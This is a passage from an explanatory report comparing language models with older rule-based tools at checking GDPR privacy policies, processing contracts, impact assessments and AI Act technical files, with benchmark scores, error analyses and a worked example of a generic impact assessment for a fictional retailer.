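| Gemini 2.5 Pro, short prompt | 74% | 100% | 85% | 77.8% | 89.0% | 79.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, detailed prompt | 88% | 92% | 90% | 92.9% | 92.9% | 89.9% |
| GPT-5.2, short prompt | 89% | 100% | 94% | 67.0% | 83.8% | 60.4% |
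| GPT-5.2, detailed prompt | 89% | 96% | 92% | 94.3% | 91.8% | 89.4% |

The older tool is AutoCompliance in the first three columns and PolicyChecker in the others. The F1 scores for Articles 13 and 14 are lower than the harmonic mean of the precision and recall beside them, probably because the researchers calculated scores separately for parts of the task and then averaged them.

The Article 13 scores and reported accuracy in all five rows fit a test of 100 verdicts, 25 of them positive. AutoCompliance found 10 of the 25 positives and raised 7 false alarms, which gives a precision of 59%, a recall of 40% and an accuracy of 78%. GPT-5.2 raised 3 false alarms with either prompt, but found all 25 positives with the short prompt and 24 with the detailed one. Its F1 scores of 94% and 92% therefore differ by a single verdict. The positives are probably cases where a required statement is missing,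 since policies of popular apps contain most of what Article 13 requires.

The model found all 25 gaps and AutoCompliance found 10, a difference too large to be luck. The model's perfect recall is less certain, because a model that finds 89% of gaps on average would still find all 25 about one time in twenty. The ten policies are also not fully independent tests, since Instagram and WhatsApp belong to the same company and probably share lawyers and wording.

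The effect of the prompt depended on the task. GPT-5.2 needed no extra guidance to find the plain list of Article 13 statements, presumably because it had learned the list in training. PolicyChecker's task is harder because the model must decide which statements apply to the company and whether each use of data has a legal basis. On that task, GPT-5.2 scored below the rule-based program from 2023 until definitions were added to the prompt, which raised its F1 by 29 points. Somebody who pastes in a policy and asks whether it meets Articles 13 and 14 may therefore get a much worse answer than the model could give with definitions.

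Models also accepted indirect statements more readily than the older tools did. One policy mentioned checking users' identity before giving them access to their data. AutoCompliance did not count this as a statement of the right of access, but a model and the researchers did. That reading is reasonable when the task is to find statements, but a strict lawyer might find that the sentence does not tell users they have this right.

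The other four tools did different jobs. PoliGraph, a program from 2023 that maps a policy's terms as a network, looked for terms that do not fit California's privacy law. It raised 6 flags, 4 of them correct, while GPT-5.2 with the short prompt raised 149, 79 of them correct. When the task was to list the data types, recipients and purposes in all ten policies, PoliGraph had the highest precision (98.2%) but found only half of them. Its F1 score was 67.1%, compared with 81% to 88.2% for the models. PolicyPulse and Purpliance break sentences down into who does what with which data. On a sample of the ten policies, PolicyPulse's precision was 55.4%, compared with 65.0% to 88.1% for the models. Purpliance's precision was 79.8%, higher than GPT-5.2's with either prompt but lower than Gemini's with the detailed one.

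Aryal and colleagues spent about $350 on model use for the whole project, including supplementary runs. The older tools cost nothing to run once installed, and a developer can trace each of their mistakes to a particular rule or component. The researchers therefore recommend using simple programs for routine items and models for sentences that need interpretation.

### Contradictions inside a policy

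The sixth tool, PolicyLint, looks for contradictions, a much harder task for both the tools and the models. It reported five, all in the policy of the clothing retailer Shein, and all five were false. PoliGraph, which re-examines PolicyLint's results, correctly discarded them. The models found real contradictions but also reported many false ones. Two of the researchers judged every reported contradiction and counted borderline cases as wrong.

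They also repeated the test with the general instructions in a system prompt, a separate field that stays the same for every policy. The table shows correct flags out of all flags raised.

| | Single prompt | Precision | With a system prompt | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, short prompt | 6 of 35 | 17.1% | 9 of 39 | 23.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, detailed prompt | 7 of 28 | 25.0% | 6 of 24 | 25.0% |
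| GPT-5.2, short prompt | 4 of 44 | 9.1% | 10 of 51 | 19.6% |
| GPT-5.2, detailed prompt | 5 of 19 | 26.3% | 5 of 24 | 20.8% |

The 22 correct flags in the single-prompt test covered 18 different contradictions, and 15 of those were each found by only one of the four setups. The best setup found 7. Because the setups overlapped so little, the ten policies probably contain further contradictions that no setup found, so the best setup's true recall is probably below 7 out of 18. A person checking the flags from all four setups would read 126 flags according to the paper's table (its text gives 120) to find 18 contradictions, or about seven flags for each.

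Aryal and colleagues conclude that the system prompt made no substantial difference. That is true of the highest precision, but GPT-5.2's correct flags with the short prompt rose from 4 to 10 in the new format. Whether the format or chance caused the increase, the same model gave quite different lists when asked the same question in two reasonable ways. Adding a worked example to the detailed prompt left precision at about 23% for both models.

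Definitions in the prompt helped by ruling out superficial conflicts. WhatsApp's policy names its Irish company as the provider for European users and elsewhere sends privacy enquiries to its US company. The model flagged these two sentences when given a short prompt but not when given the detailed one. Large companies' policies contain many such pairs, such as a general rule and an exception, or statements that apply to different regions.

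Even flags that the researchers accepted can be debatable. In its privacy policy, TikTok denies sharing data for "cross-context behavioral advertising," California's legal term for advertising based on people's activity on other companies' services. Elsewhere in the policy, it describes sharing data with partners for purposes that include advertising. Both statements can be true if the partners do another kind of advertising. The researchers counted them as a contradiction because the second might include the kind that TikTok says it doesn't share data for.

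The models rarely invented their evidence. They had to quote the two sentences behind each flag, and 92.2% to 98.2% of the quotations, depending on the setup, closely matched the policy. The other quotations that the researchers examined were shortened or merged sentences. A reviewer can therefore find the two sentences quickly but still has to decide whether they conflict, and at least seven out of ten flags in this test were wrong.

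### Marking the exact words

To check a verdict, a reviewer needs to see the words it depends on. Cory and colleagues tried to mark these words with a language model, using a list of 21 requirements drawn from Articles 13 and 14. For each match, the model outputs the phrase, the requirement it addresses, and whether it confirms or denies the practice ("we collect" or "we do not collect"). In the sentence "You have the right to access and delete your data", the model should mark one phrase for access and another for erasure. The same model then reviews its marks and may change, delete or add some.

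Six experts created the reference labels for the policies of 200 apps available in Germany. Two people independently corrected marks that a model had made, and a panel settled their disagreements. This produced 25,260 marks and took about 30 minutes per policy, not counting the panel. At that pace, the full collection of 703,791 policies would take one person about 200 working years. Starting from a model's marks saved time, but the reviewers may have missed some of the same phrases as the model, which would make the scores slightly too high.

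Cory and colleagues scored the results twice. The label score covers whether the model assigned the right requirements to a passage. The phrase score covers whether it also marked the right words, which the researchers decided by computing the similarity of two phrases:

similarity = (word overlap + similarity of meaning) / 2

Word overlap is the number of words the two phrases share, divided by the number of different words in both together. Another program estimates how similar the phrases are in meaning. If the experts marked "your delivery address" and the model marked "delivery address", the overlap is 2/3. With a meaning score of 0.95, the similarity is the average of the two, 0.81. A mark counts as correct if the similarity exceeds a set threshold.

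The March 2025 version of the study tested eight models, all from 2024 or January 2025. These are their F1 scores.

| Model | Labels, first pass | Labels, after self-review | Phrases, first pass | Phrases, after self-review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.729 | 0.725 | 0.589 | 0.577 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.660 | 0.644 | 0.384 | 0.389 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.642 | 0.541 | 0.479 | 0.480 |
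| GPT-4o mini | 0.625 | 0.604 | 0.459 | 0.441 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.568 | 0.601 | 0.350 | 0.360 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.539 | 0.522 | 0.454 | 0.453 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.472 | 0.370 | 0.230 | 0.232 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 0.309 | 0.388 | 0.405 | 0.358 |

Asking the models to review their own work raised label recall in seven of the eight but lowered the label F1 score in six, because they mostly added marks, many of them wrong. DeepSeek-R1 70B made nearly six times as many marks after its review as before.

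Scores also varied by requirement. GPT-4o reached a phrase score of 0.80 for the controller's name and 0.86 for its contact details. No model exceeded 0.39 for the storage period, which policies tend to explain in long sentences with many conditions. Models confused the controller's contact details with those of its data protection officer. They also had trouble telling a purpose from a legal basis or a legitimate interest, because policies rarely make the distinction clear.

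The phrase scores understate how well the models would do at checking whether a policy contains each required statement. Models often marked a list such as "name, e-mail address and browser type" as one phrase where the experts marked three, which lowers the score but doesn't hide a missing statement. But if a model mistakes a purpose for a legal basis, a policy that states no legal basis can appear to state one.

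The version that Cory, Rieder and colleagues (2026) published under the same title covers seven models, adds a second annotation scheme, and classifies passages and retrieves relevant material before the marking step. Splitting the task this way significantly improved accuracy, especially for requirements that policies state in a standard form. The scores in the table therefore come from an early design as well as older models. They are also not comparable with GPT-5.2's 94%, which is for the easier task of judging whether a statement appears anywhere in a policy.

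### A hundred Saudi shops

Alashwali and Alhuzali tested GPT-5 on privacy policies under Saudi Arabia's Personal Data Protection Law, which has applied in full since 2024. They picked 100 online shops from Google results. These were the sort of websites an authority would meet in an ordinary survey, and many were small. For each of the 91 shops that had a privacy policy, they asked whether the policy gave a storage period or the criteria for one, mentioned the right to have data destroyed, mentioned the right to a copy, and described a way to complain. Two researchers answered separately and then agreed on a joint answer. GPT-5 answered the same questions once, in August 2025, with "yes", "no" or "other".

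| Question | Two humans working independently (kappa) | GPT-5 and the joint human answer: agreement | Kappa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Storage period | 0.71 | 96% | 0.91 |
| Destruction | 0.72 | 92% | 0.85 |
| Copy | 0.67 | 58% | 0.31 |
| Complaint | 0.73 | 81% | 0.64 |

On the first two questions, GPT-5 agreed with the joint answer more closely than the two researchers had agreed with each other. A joint answer is easier to match than one person's first attempt because it contains fewer mistakes, so this result does not show that GPT-5 read the policies better than either researcher.

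The researchers reviewed all 66 disagreements and attributed only 2 to plain errors by GPT-5, which had mistaken general contact details in a page's footer for a complaints channel. Another 4 were the researchers' own mistakes. They had missed, among other things, a storage period in an introductory paragraph and a statement inside one of 26 collapsible menus, where the browser's search did not reach it.

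In 40 cases GPT-5 was stricter than the researchers, and 31 of those concerned the right to a copy. The question asked about a copy "in a readable and clear format", which is the wording of the law. GPT-5 rejected policies that promised a copy without mentioning the format, while the researchers accepted them because they contained the essential promise. Both readings are defensible, but much of the low score is due to the wording of the prompt, which was stricter than the researchers intended.

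In the remaining 20 cases, GPT-5 was more lenient. In half of these, it confused legal systems. Under the GDPR, the right of access includes a copy of the data, but Saudi law treats access and copies as separate rights. GPT-5 accepted policies that mentioned only access or portability. The prompt contained the policy, the question and the permitted answers, but not the articles of the Saudi law, and many of the policies borrowed their wording from Europe. The model apparently applied European law to them.

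The researchers asked GPT-5 coarse questions and looked for the details by hand. Of the policies that mentioned the right to destruction, 82% gave no response time. The figure was 86% for copies and access and 89% for complaints. All 42 policies that dealt with storage gave criteria such as "as long as necessary", but only 8 gave a specific period. The details the researchers looked for came from the law, its implementing regulation and the authority's non-binding guideline, so a policy without a response time does not necessarily break the law. Still, GPT-5 would have reported most of these policies as complete. Trolley's sentence about keeping order data "for as long as we need them" would also have passed.

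The storage period was the item on which GPT-5 did best in the Saudi study, but it was among the items with the worst results in the study by Cory and colleagues. The two studies used different models and also asked different questions. Seeing that a policy contains something about storage is easy, but marking the exact words that set the period and its conditions is much harder.

### Disagreement among annotators

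People can disagree about whether a privacy policy identifies the controller and gives its contact details. Nenadic, Rodriguez and Calandrino (2026), in *Overcoming Language Barriers*, measured how consistently three annotators with legal or privacy training answered yes-or-no questions about 20 policies. Krippendorff's alpha, which like kappa corrects for chance agreement, was 0.93 for the right to complain and for the right to erasure, but only 0.67 for the controller's identity and contact details. The researchers dropped a question about the data protection officer because policies used inconsistent terms for the role, and left out the storage period because it has no simple yes-or-no answer. They acknowledge that their method cannot measure how good a disclosure is.

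A model will score higher on a test that keeps only the items on which people agree than on a full Article 13 list. *Building a Long Text Privacy Policy Corpus with Multi-Class Labels* (2025) takes the opposite approach. Its corpus covers the policies of 149 firms on 64 points of EU and US law, and its labels allow for clauses that depend on one another, silence that has a legal meaning, and questions whose right answer is "it depends".

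Researchers sometimes compare a model's F1 score with annotators' kappa, but the same verdicts can score very differently on the two measures, as in the first section's example of 1,000 policies. Aryal and colleagues tested two models on ten policies from OPP-115. Gemini 2.5 Pro with the short prompt did best, with an F1 score of 79.4% against the combined human labels. The researchers compared such scores with the annotators' kappa of 0.76 and concluded that using Gemini was like adding another annotator. A fair comparison would score one annotator against the others in the same way as the model. OPP-115 has also been public since 2016, so the models may have seen its labels in training.

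### Other languages

Most older tools work only in English because their training data and rules are in English. Language models need no separate training for each language. Nenadic and colleagues gave GPT-5 whole policies in German, French, Italian and English, 30 in each language, with one prompt covering all the questions. F1 scores exceeded 0.90 for most combinations of language and question. The annotators who created the reference labels read each policy in its original language, so translation errors did not affect the comparison.

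The researchers then used the same program to compare policies from more than 35,000 websites before and after Switzerland revised its privacy law in 2023. Swiss policies mentioned people's rights more often after the revision, even where Swiss law does not require it. The model can make some mistakes in this comparison, as long as it makes them at the same rate before and after, but an authority that wants to write to a particular company cannot rely on errors cancelling out.

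There is less evidence for languages outside Europe. Of the 91 Saudi policies, 58 were in Arabic, but GPT-5's scores combine both languages. Alashwali and Alhuzali also report two small studies by other researchers. In one, the best F1 score for identifying data types in the Japanese policies of 19 apps was 0.57. In the other, the best F1 score on three Indonesian policies was 0.52. These studies used different tasks and models from the Swiss study, so their scores cannot show how much language affects performance.

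### How errors add up over a checklist

The effect described earlier for Article 13's twelve points grows with the length of the list. If a checker is right 95% of the time on each of 21 independent items, the chance that the entire report is right is:

0.95^21 ≈ 0.34

| Accuracy per item | Wrong items per policy, on average | Policies with all 21 items right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 2.1 | 11% |
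| 95% | 1.05 | 34% |
| 97% | 0.63 | 53% |
| 99% | 0.21 | 81% |
| 99.5% | 0.1 | 90% |

The last column assumes that errors are independent. In practice they cluster, for instance when a failed extraction makes nearly every item wrong. Clustering means more reports with no errors and more errors on average in the rest. The average number of errors across all reports stays the same, because it depends only on the accuracy per item.

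GPT-5.2 with the short prompt was 97% accurate on the Article 13 items of Aryal and colleagues. It made three errors across ten policies, so at least seven of the ten reports were entirely right. On the four Saudi questions, after the researchers had corrected their own mistakes, GPT-5's accuracy was 98%, 95%, 58% and 81%. If its errors were independent, it would get all four answers right for only about 44% of policies (0.98 × 0.95 × 0.58 × 0.81), mostly because of the 58% on the question about copies. A single badly worded question can therefore put an error in most reports even when the rest of the checklist works well.

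Suppose an authority runs a checker with 95% accuracy per item on 1,000 policies that contain all 21 statements. The checker would falsely report about 1,050 statements as missing, spread over about 660 firms if the errors were independent. Someone would have to look for the reported statements in each firm's policy before writing to the firm.

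## Judging contracts, impact assessments and technical files

A privacy policy can include every statement that Article 13 requires and still tell readers very little. Unpublished documents such as processing contracts and impact assessments can have the same problem. They protect people only if their content is specific and their reasoning is sound, which is harder to check than whether a storage period is missing.

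### From Article 28 to a checklist

Article 28 is easier to turn into a checklist than most of the GDPR because it lists what a contract must contain. Amaral, Azeem and colleagues (2022) did this in *NLP-based Automated Compliance Checking of Data Processing Agreements against GDPR*, working with three lawyers from Linklaters in sessions totalling 46 hours. They read Article 28 and the articles it refers to, split the compound sentences, and rewrote each piece as a single duty. One sentence of Article 28(3) became four requirements: the duration of the processing, its nature and purpose, the types of personal data, and the categories of people concerned.

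The result was 45 requirements, of which the lawyers considered 26 mandatory and 19 good practice. Two of the mandatory ones, the identity and contact details of the controller and of the processor, are not in the GDPR. The lawyers strongly recommended them because nobody can check the other duties without knowing who owes them. So the list includes some professional opinion, even though it was built from an unusually concrete article.

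Amaral and colleagues' program then compares the contract with the list, without using a generative model. It splits every requirement into parts. In "the processor shall process personal data only on documented instructions from the controller", the processor is the actor, processing is the action, personal data are the object, and the documented instructions are the constraint. The program splits each sentence of the contract in the same way and looks for matching parts. If a sentence lacks the constraint, the program can show the user exactly which words are missing.

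### Scores on real contracts

Amaral and colleagues developed the program on 24 real contracts and tested it on 30 others, checking each against 45 requirements, for a total of 1,350 verdicts. Human annotators had found 750 violations, some of them of optional requirements. The program found 618 of these and raised 76 false alarms. A different checker, described in *ML-based Compliance Verification of Data Processing Agreements against GDPR*, used machine learning to predict which kinds of information a contract contains. On 30 contracts, it found 483 of 582 violations and raised 93 false alarms.

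*A Multi-solution Study on GDPR AI-enabled Completeness Checking of DPAs* (Azeem and Abualhaija, 2023) compared ten classifiers on a larger collection of 163 contracts, with 30 kept for testing. The best two were BERT and RoBERTa, early language models that classify text but do not write replies. The F1 scores in the table are calculated from the published counts or from precision and recall.

| Checker | Precision | Recall | F1 |
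| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comparison of sentence parts | 89.1% | 82.4% | 85.6% |
| Machine learning on information types | 83.9% | 83.0% | 83.4% |
| BERT | 75.1% | 90.1% | 81.9% |
| RoBERTa | 69.8% | 96.6% | 81.0% |

The researchers used different test designs, so the small gaps between the rows mean little. The score in the first row is also inflated because more than half of the 1,350 correct verdicts were "violated". A program that reported every requirement as violated in every contract would reach an F1 score of 71%. The checker's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, works out at about 0.69.

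Azeem and Abualhaija ranked their classifiers by the F2 score, which gives recall more weight than precision:

F2 = 5 × precision × recall / (4 × precision + recall)

RoBERTa scores 89.7% on this measure and BERT scores 86.7%, but BERT is slightly ahead on F1, so a vendor could truthfully advertise either one as the best.

Hassani, Sabetzadeh and colleagues ran the first test of generative models in *Rethinking Legal Compliance Automation* (2024). They gave several models a passage from a contract and 46 rules, and asked which rule, if any, the passage satisfied. They did this once with single sentences and once with the surrounding paragraph included.

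| Model | Accuracy, single sentence | Accuracy, with paragraph |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 41% | 81% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 33% | 69% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 30% | 63% |

One contract listed "Ordinary contact information on relevant employees from the Data Controller" under the heading "Personal Data". GPT-4 Turbo could not tell from that line alone whether the contract stated the types of data, but it recognised that the contract did when it also saw the heading and the rest of the list. As with privacy policies, newer models avoid this problem by reading the whole document at once.

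Hassani and colleagues called their results preliminary. They had not finished the test set, and they compared GPT-4 Turbo with a BERT classifier on only two common rules. On those rules, GPT-4 Turbo's F1 score was above 80% and BERT's averaged 67%. Checking a typical contract with GPT-4 Turbo cost $0.27 at January 2024 prices. An industry partner estimated that its own compliance work took three experts two weeks per client.

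### What a satisfied requirement can hide

A score against reference labels can only be as strict as the labels. *Explainable Compliance Detection with Multi-Hop Natural Language Inference on Assurance Case Structure* (Ikhwantri and Marijan, 2025) reuses the annotated contracts and prints one of the labelled pairs. The requirement is that the processor help the controller consult the supervisory authority before starting high-risk processing. In the paired clause, the processor promises, "at the controller's reasonable expense on a time and materials basis", to fulfil any applicable data protection law. The label marks this clause as satisfying the requirement.

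The clause does not mention an authority, a consultation or a risk. A controller with an urgent question from the authority would learn from the clause only that help costs money. An introductory line elsewhere in the contract may name the duty, but a checker given only this sentence has no access to that line. Either way, training a checker on such labels teaches it to accept catch-all clauses, and a stricter model loses points for rejecting them.

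Clauses can also satisfy only part of a requirement. Amaral and colleagues give the example of a processor that promises to help with notifying data breaches but does not say who will be notified. The GDPR has separate duties for telling the authority and telling the people affected, so the clause only partly meets each requirement. Their program scores each match by the share of the expected parts it found. They calculated that a person who rechecked only matches scoring 0.5 or less, about 12 statements per contract, would raise accuracy by 6.4 percentage points. That review would skip a breach clause that lacks only the recipient, because it would score well above 0.5.

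A clause that looks fine by itself can fail because of another clause. Suppose Trolley's contract with its newsletter company promises to delete all "Customer Data" when the service ends. Twelve pages earlier, the definitions exclude "usage data" from that term, and usage data include a record of every link each customer clicked. A checker that checks each requirement separately would find the deletion clause and pass it, even though the clause doesn't cover those records.

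In *COMPACT*, Singh, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of reading on ordinary commercial contracts. They mapped how clauses in 633 real contracts define, limit or depend on one another. GPT-4o then wrote 4,700 scenarios that require combining several clauses to judge. Some describe a breach with a plausible excuse, and others describe correct conduct that looks suspicious. The tested models had to label each scenario "compliant", "non-compliant" or "not applicable". Models without special training got 34% to 57% right, while always giving the most common answer would have scored 36%. Singh and colleagues selected difficult combinations of clauses, so the error rate on a routine contract should be much lower. Training on similar scenarios improved the models' scores by 22 to 43 percentage points, which suggests that the weakness is partly due to a lack of relevant training.

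A presence check also misses timing. *Code-as-Auditor* (Kim, Kwack et al., 2026) describes a Korean agency that passed 170 million facial images to 24 companies in June 2020. Korean law requires a controller to disclose such outsourcing. A language model concluded that the agency had complied, because it had published the details and the list of companies on its website. But the agency published them on 20 October 2021, some 16 months after it handed over the images. The paper's remedy is to expand each checklist item into questions about who, what, when and where. Asking whether the agency had disclosed the details by June 2020, as well as whether it disclosed them at all, changes the answer.

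### Writing the same impact assessment twenty times

Article 35 gives much less detail to check against than Article 28. It names four things an impact assessment must contain but leaves the form open. *From Regulation to Implementation* (Bücheler, Watson and Richards), a Purdue University study published in August 2026, measured how much this openness affects models that write such assessments. It did not test models on judging finished assessments.

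Five models received the same description of a processing scenario and one of four prompts. The "low" prompt left the choice of sections to the model. The "baseline" prompt quoted Article 35(7), and the "medium" prompt summarised it in plain language. The "high" prompt broke the four parts of Article 35(7) into 21 items, such as the legal basis, the retention period, and the likelihood and severity of each risk. Each model wrote 20 assessments per prompt, with a fairly high randomness setting. The researchers scored how consistently the same fields appeared across the 20 runs, with 1.00 meaning every field appeared every time.

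| Prompt | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-4o | Ministral 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Baseline (text of the law) | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Medium | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| High (21 items) | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.78 |

Quoting the law barely improved consistency, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was slightly less consistent with the quotation than without it. The detailed list raised the three least consistent models to about 0.77. Even then, a company that generated its assessment twice could expect some sections to appear in only one version.

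Consistency is also a poor guide to quality. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Ministral 8B varied widely from run to run but included the most required fields, while Qwen produced nearly the same structure every time and left more out. Almost every assessment listed the categories of data, the people concerned, some risks and some technical security measures. Models often omitted items such as the risk remaining after all measures, the storage limits, and the mechanisms for demonstrating compliance, which appeared less than half the time on average.

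The researchers scored whether the required fields were present and complete. They did not assess whether the necessity argument was sound or whether the risks were the right ones, and they used a small set of invented cases. In a second task, the models wrote digital passports for a battery, a record that EU law will require in a fixed technical format. Nearly all of the 400 passports contained nearly all the required information, but only 13 passed the full technical validation. Software can run that validation for a battery passport, but a lawyer has to read an impact assessment to make the equivalent check.

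### Which risks models find

Testing the substance of an impact assessment requires real assessments written by experts, which are scarce under the GDPR. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that controllers do not have to publish their assessments and that no outsider automatically reviews them. US federal agencies, by contrast, must publish theirs.

For *PIA-Bench*, Zheng, Mai and colleagues (2026) collected 499 of these American assessments and kept the 73 in which they could cleanly separate the system description from the risk analysis. They gave five models only the description and asked for up to ten privacy risks and ten countermeasures. GPT-5.5 then judged whether each proposal matched one of the 451 risks or 831 countermeasures the agencies had recorded. The best model, GPT-5.4 mini, reached an F1 score of 0.40 on risks and 0.42 on countermeasures.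 The other four were small open models from 2024 and early 2025, and none of the five was among the strongest available in 2026.

Zheng and colleagues also measured how well a generic answer would score by comparing each system's assessment with the real assessment of a different, randomly chosen system. These mismatched texts still scored about 0.19, roughly half the best model's score.

The models missed 31% of the security risks, such as unauthorised access, but 91% of the risks that people could not see, correct or challenge what an agency held about them. This is a serious weakness for work under the GDPR, where an impact assessment has to cover risks to people's rights and freedoms as well as the safety of the database. The scores understate the models' performance in one respect, because a genuine risk that the agency had overlooked counted as a wrong answer. Even so, Zheng and colleagues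 concluded that models are not yet suitable for automating formal assessments.

People assess privacy risks better when a language model assists them. In *Privy* (2025), 24 practitioners assessed the privacy risks of AI product ideas, 12 with a tool that used a language model and 12 with a template version of the same tool. Thirteen privacy experts independently graded the results and rated the model-assisted assessments higher on every measure, including the quality of the risks identified. The model's examples gave people without privacy training something to compare their own ideas with. The study compared them only with other non-specialists using a template, so it doesn't show how their assessments would compare with those of an experienced data protection officer.

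Good writing can also influence expert graders. In *Evaluating the Performance of LLMs in Drafting NIH Data Management Plans* (2026), 21 specialists, mostly librarians and data managers, rated plans for handling research data, a related type of document. They mostly liked the plans written by a GPT model, and only 3 of the 21 recognised them as machine-written. They rated a Llama model's plans lower, especially on privacy and data sharing, and 15 of the 21 recognised those as machine-written. Readers therefore cannot rely on clumsy prose to reveal an assessment that nobody thought through.

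### Ten models grade 120 technical files

The closest test that uses legal experts' graded judgments concerns a different law, the EU AI Act. The Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems to keep technical documentation, a file describing how they developed and tested each system. In *AIReg-Bench*, first posted in October 2025, Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2026) asked models and lawyers to grade excerpts from such files.

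Real files are confidential, so the researchers had GPT-4.1 mini write 120 excerpts. These covered eight kinds of system, such as credit scoring and exam proctoring, and five articles of the Act, on risk management, data governance, record keeping, human oversight, and accuracy and security. For each excerpt, the model first wrote a plan for whether and how the system should breach the article, then wrote the excerpt. The researchers steered a third of the excerpts towards compliance.

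Six people with legal training, from law students to qualified lawyers, graded the excerpts, with three people grading each one. They scored the probability of compliance from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high), and the median of the three scores became the reference label. Ten models then scored the same excerpts with the text of the article in the prompt.

Marino and colleagues used a weighted kappa, in which the penalty for a disagreement grows with the square of the distance:

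penalty = (difference in points / 4)²

When the experts gave a 5, a model that gives a 4 receives one-sixteenth of the penalty it would receive for giving a 1. The "average gap" column shows how far a model's scores were above or below the experts' on average.

| Model | Weighted kappa | Rank correlation | Average gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.863 | 0.856 | −0.23 |
| GPT-5 | 0.849 | 0.838 | −0.07 |
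| Grok 4 | 0.829 | 0.829 | +0.24 |
| GPT-4o | 0.775 | 0.842 | +0.46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.772 | 0.779 | −0.15 |
| Grok 3 mini | 0.730 | 0.810 | +0.49 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.729 | 0.825 | −0.11 |
| o3 | 0.723 | 0.809 | −0.19 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.696 | 0.757 | +0.26 |
| o3 mini | 0.624 | 0.798 | +0.74 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's score was within one point of the median expert's on all but 7 of the 120 excerpts. That is close, but one point can be the difference between a 3, meaning compliance is uncertain, and a 2, meaning the system probably breaches the law.

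Half of the models graded more generously than the experts. The most extreme was o3 mini, which scored above them on 54.2% of excerpts and below them on 1.7%. These models look better on rank correlation, which measures only whether a model puts the files in the same order as the experts. GPT-4o ordered the files slightly better than GPT-5, and o3 mini ordered them better than Claude Sonnet 4. The generous models' main fault was giving too many points across the board, which a user could correct by raising the pass mark if some expert-graded files are available to set it. Asking for stricter grading worked less well. When Marino and colleagues told GPT-4o to be "harsh" and "critical", it graded less generously but did worse on the other three measures.

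*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) reports a similar pattern in Poland, where GPT-4o graded several models' answers to the qualifying exam for members of the National Board of Appeal. GPT-4o gave every answer a higher mark than the human examining committee did. The two roughly agreed on style and language, but GPT-4o overlooked many of the weaknesses in legal substance that the committee had found, and it barely distinguished good answers from bad ones. This was a worse failure than in the AI Act test, because changing the pass mark would not separate the good answers from the bad.

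The human graders also disagreed considerably. Their agreement in the AI Act test was 0.651 by Krippendorff's alpha. Two of the six accounted for much of the disagreement, one scoring about 0.9 points too low on average and the other 0.6 too high. Without them, alpha would have been 0.786. The gap between those two graders is twice o3 mini's upward bias. One credit scoring file received grades of 1, 5 and 5, so a company's result could have depended on which lawyer it asked.

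### From the AI Act to data protection

Judging documents under the AI Act is similar to judging them under the GDPR. The AI Act requires appropriate risk management and security, much as Article 32 of the GDPR requires appropriate security measures, and in both cases the company under review writes the document. The warning that models may grade too generously also applies, since it doesn't depend on anything specific to the AI Act. A data protection officer who wants to use a model for grading would do well to test it first on a few dozen old assessments and compare its marks with those of colleagues.

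The kappa values do not transfer to real files, partly because of how the researchers made the test files. A model planned each defect and then wrote an excerpt around it, so the defect tends to be in the text, whereas real assessments often fail because of something the company never considered. Each excerpt also addressed a single article, which the prompt named, while a reviewer of a real file must first work out which rules matter.

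The AI Act is also newer than the GDPR. No court had interpreted it when the experts graded the files, so the experts and the models both worked from the text alone. Courts have interpreted the GDPR for years, so a reasonable reading of its text can be wrong because of a judgment, as with the 2025 ruling on coded data. Finally, the five articles in the test mostly concern how well the maker built and controls its system. In a GDPR assessment, the assessor must also decide whether the organisation needs to process the data at all.

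### A complete document that fails

Suppose Trolley wants to predict from shopping baskets which customers are pregnant or diabetic, and to send them special offers. It asks a model to draft the impact assessment, and the draft covers all four parts of Article 35(7).

| Required part | Trolley's assessment | What is missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Description of the processing | "Trolley analyses customer data with modern methods to personalise offers." | That it infers pregnancy and illness |
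| Necessity and proportionality | "The analysis is necessary for personalisation and proportionate to this aim." | Whether offers based on what customers choose to tell Trolley would work as well |
| Risks to people | "Unauthorised persons could gain access to customer data." | That a parent or partner sees a pregnancy offer on a shared account |
| Measures | "Encryption, access controls and staff training reduce the risk to a low level." | Any way for a customer to refuse the prediction or correct a wrong one |

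A checker that looks for the four parts finds all of them, the prose is clear, and no sentence is false. But the assessment never mentions the use of data that made it necessary, and its second row states a conclusion where the law requires an assessment. The only risk it names is of the kind that Zheng and colleagues' models found most easily, and the risks it omits include the kind those models nearly always missed. If Trolley has a similar model review the draft, the reviewer may well overlook the same things as the author.

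This can happen without anyone at Trolley intending it (deliberately writing to please a checker is a separate problem). A model produces generic text when the prompt contains few facts, and a busy employee who starts from a template can do the same. A quick test is whether a bank could put its own name on the assessment without making any sentence untrue. If it could, the text contains no information about Trolley.

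Developers can build this into the questions they put to a model. "Does the assessment address necessity?" encourages the model to say yes, so it is better to ask "Which less intrusive alternative did the company consider, and why did it reject it?" The model then has to find a fact in the document, and it should be allowed to answer that there is none. For the risks, developers can ask "Who could be harmed if the prediction is right, and who if it is wrong?" Trolley's assessment contains no answer to the last two questions. A person can confirm that in a minute by reading its four sentences, but could overlook the same gaps much more easily in a fluent assessment of 60 pages.

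## Deciding whether a described practice is lawful

Trolley's draft assessment failed because nobody had written down what the company planned to do. Once someone has described a practice, they can ask a model whether the GDPR allows it. Researchers test this step by giving models short descriptions, often of fewer than 70 words, and asking them to answer prohibited, permitted or not applicable.

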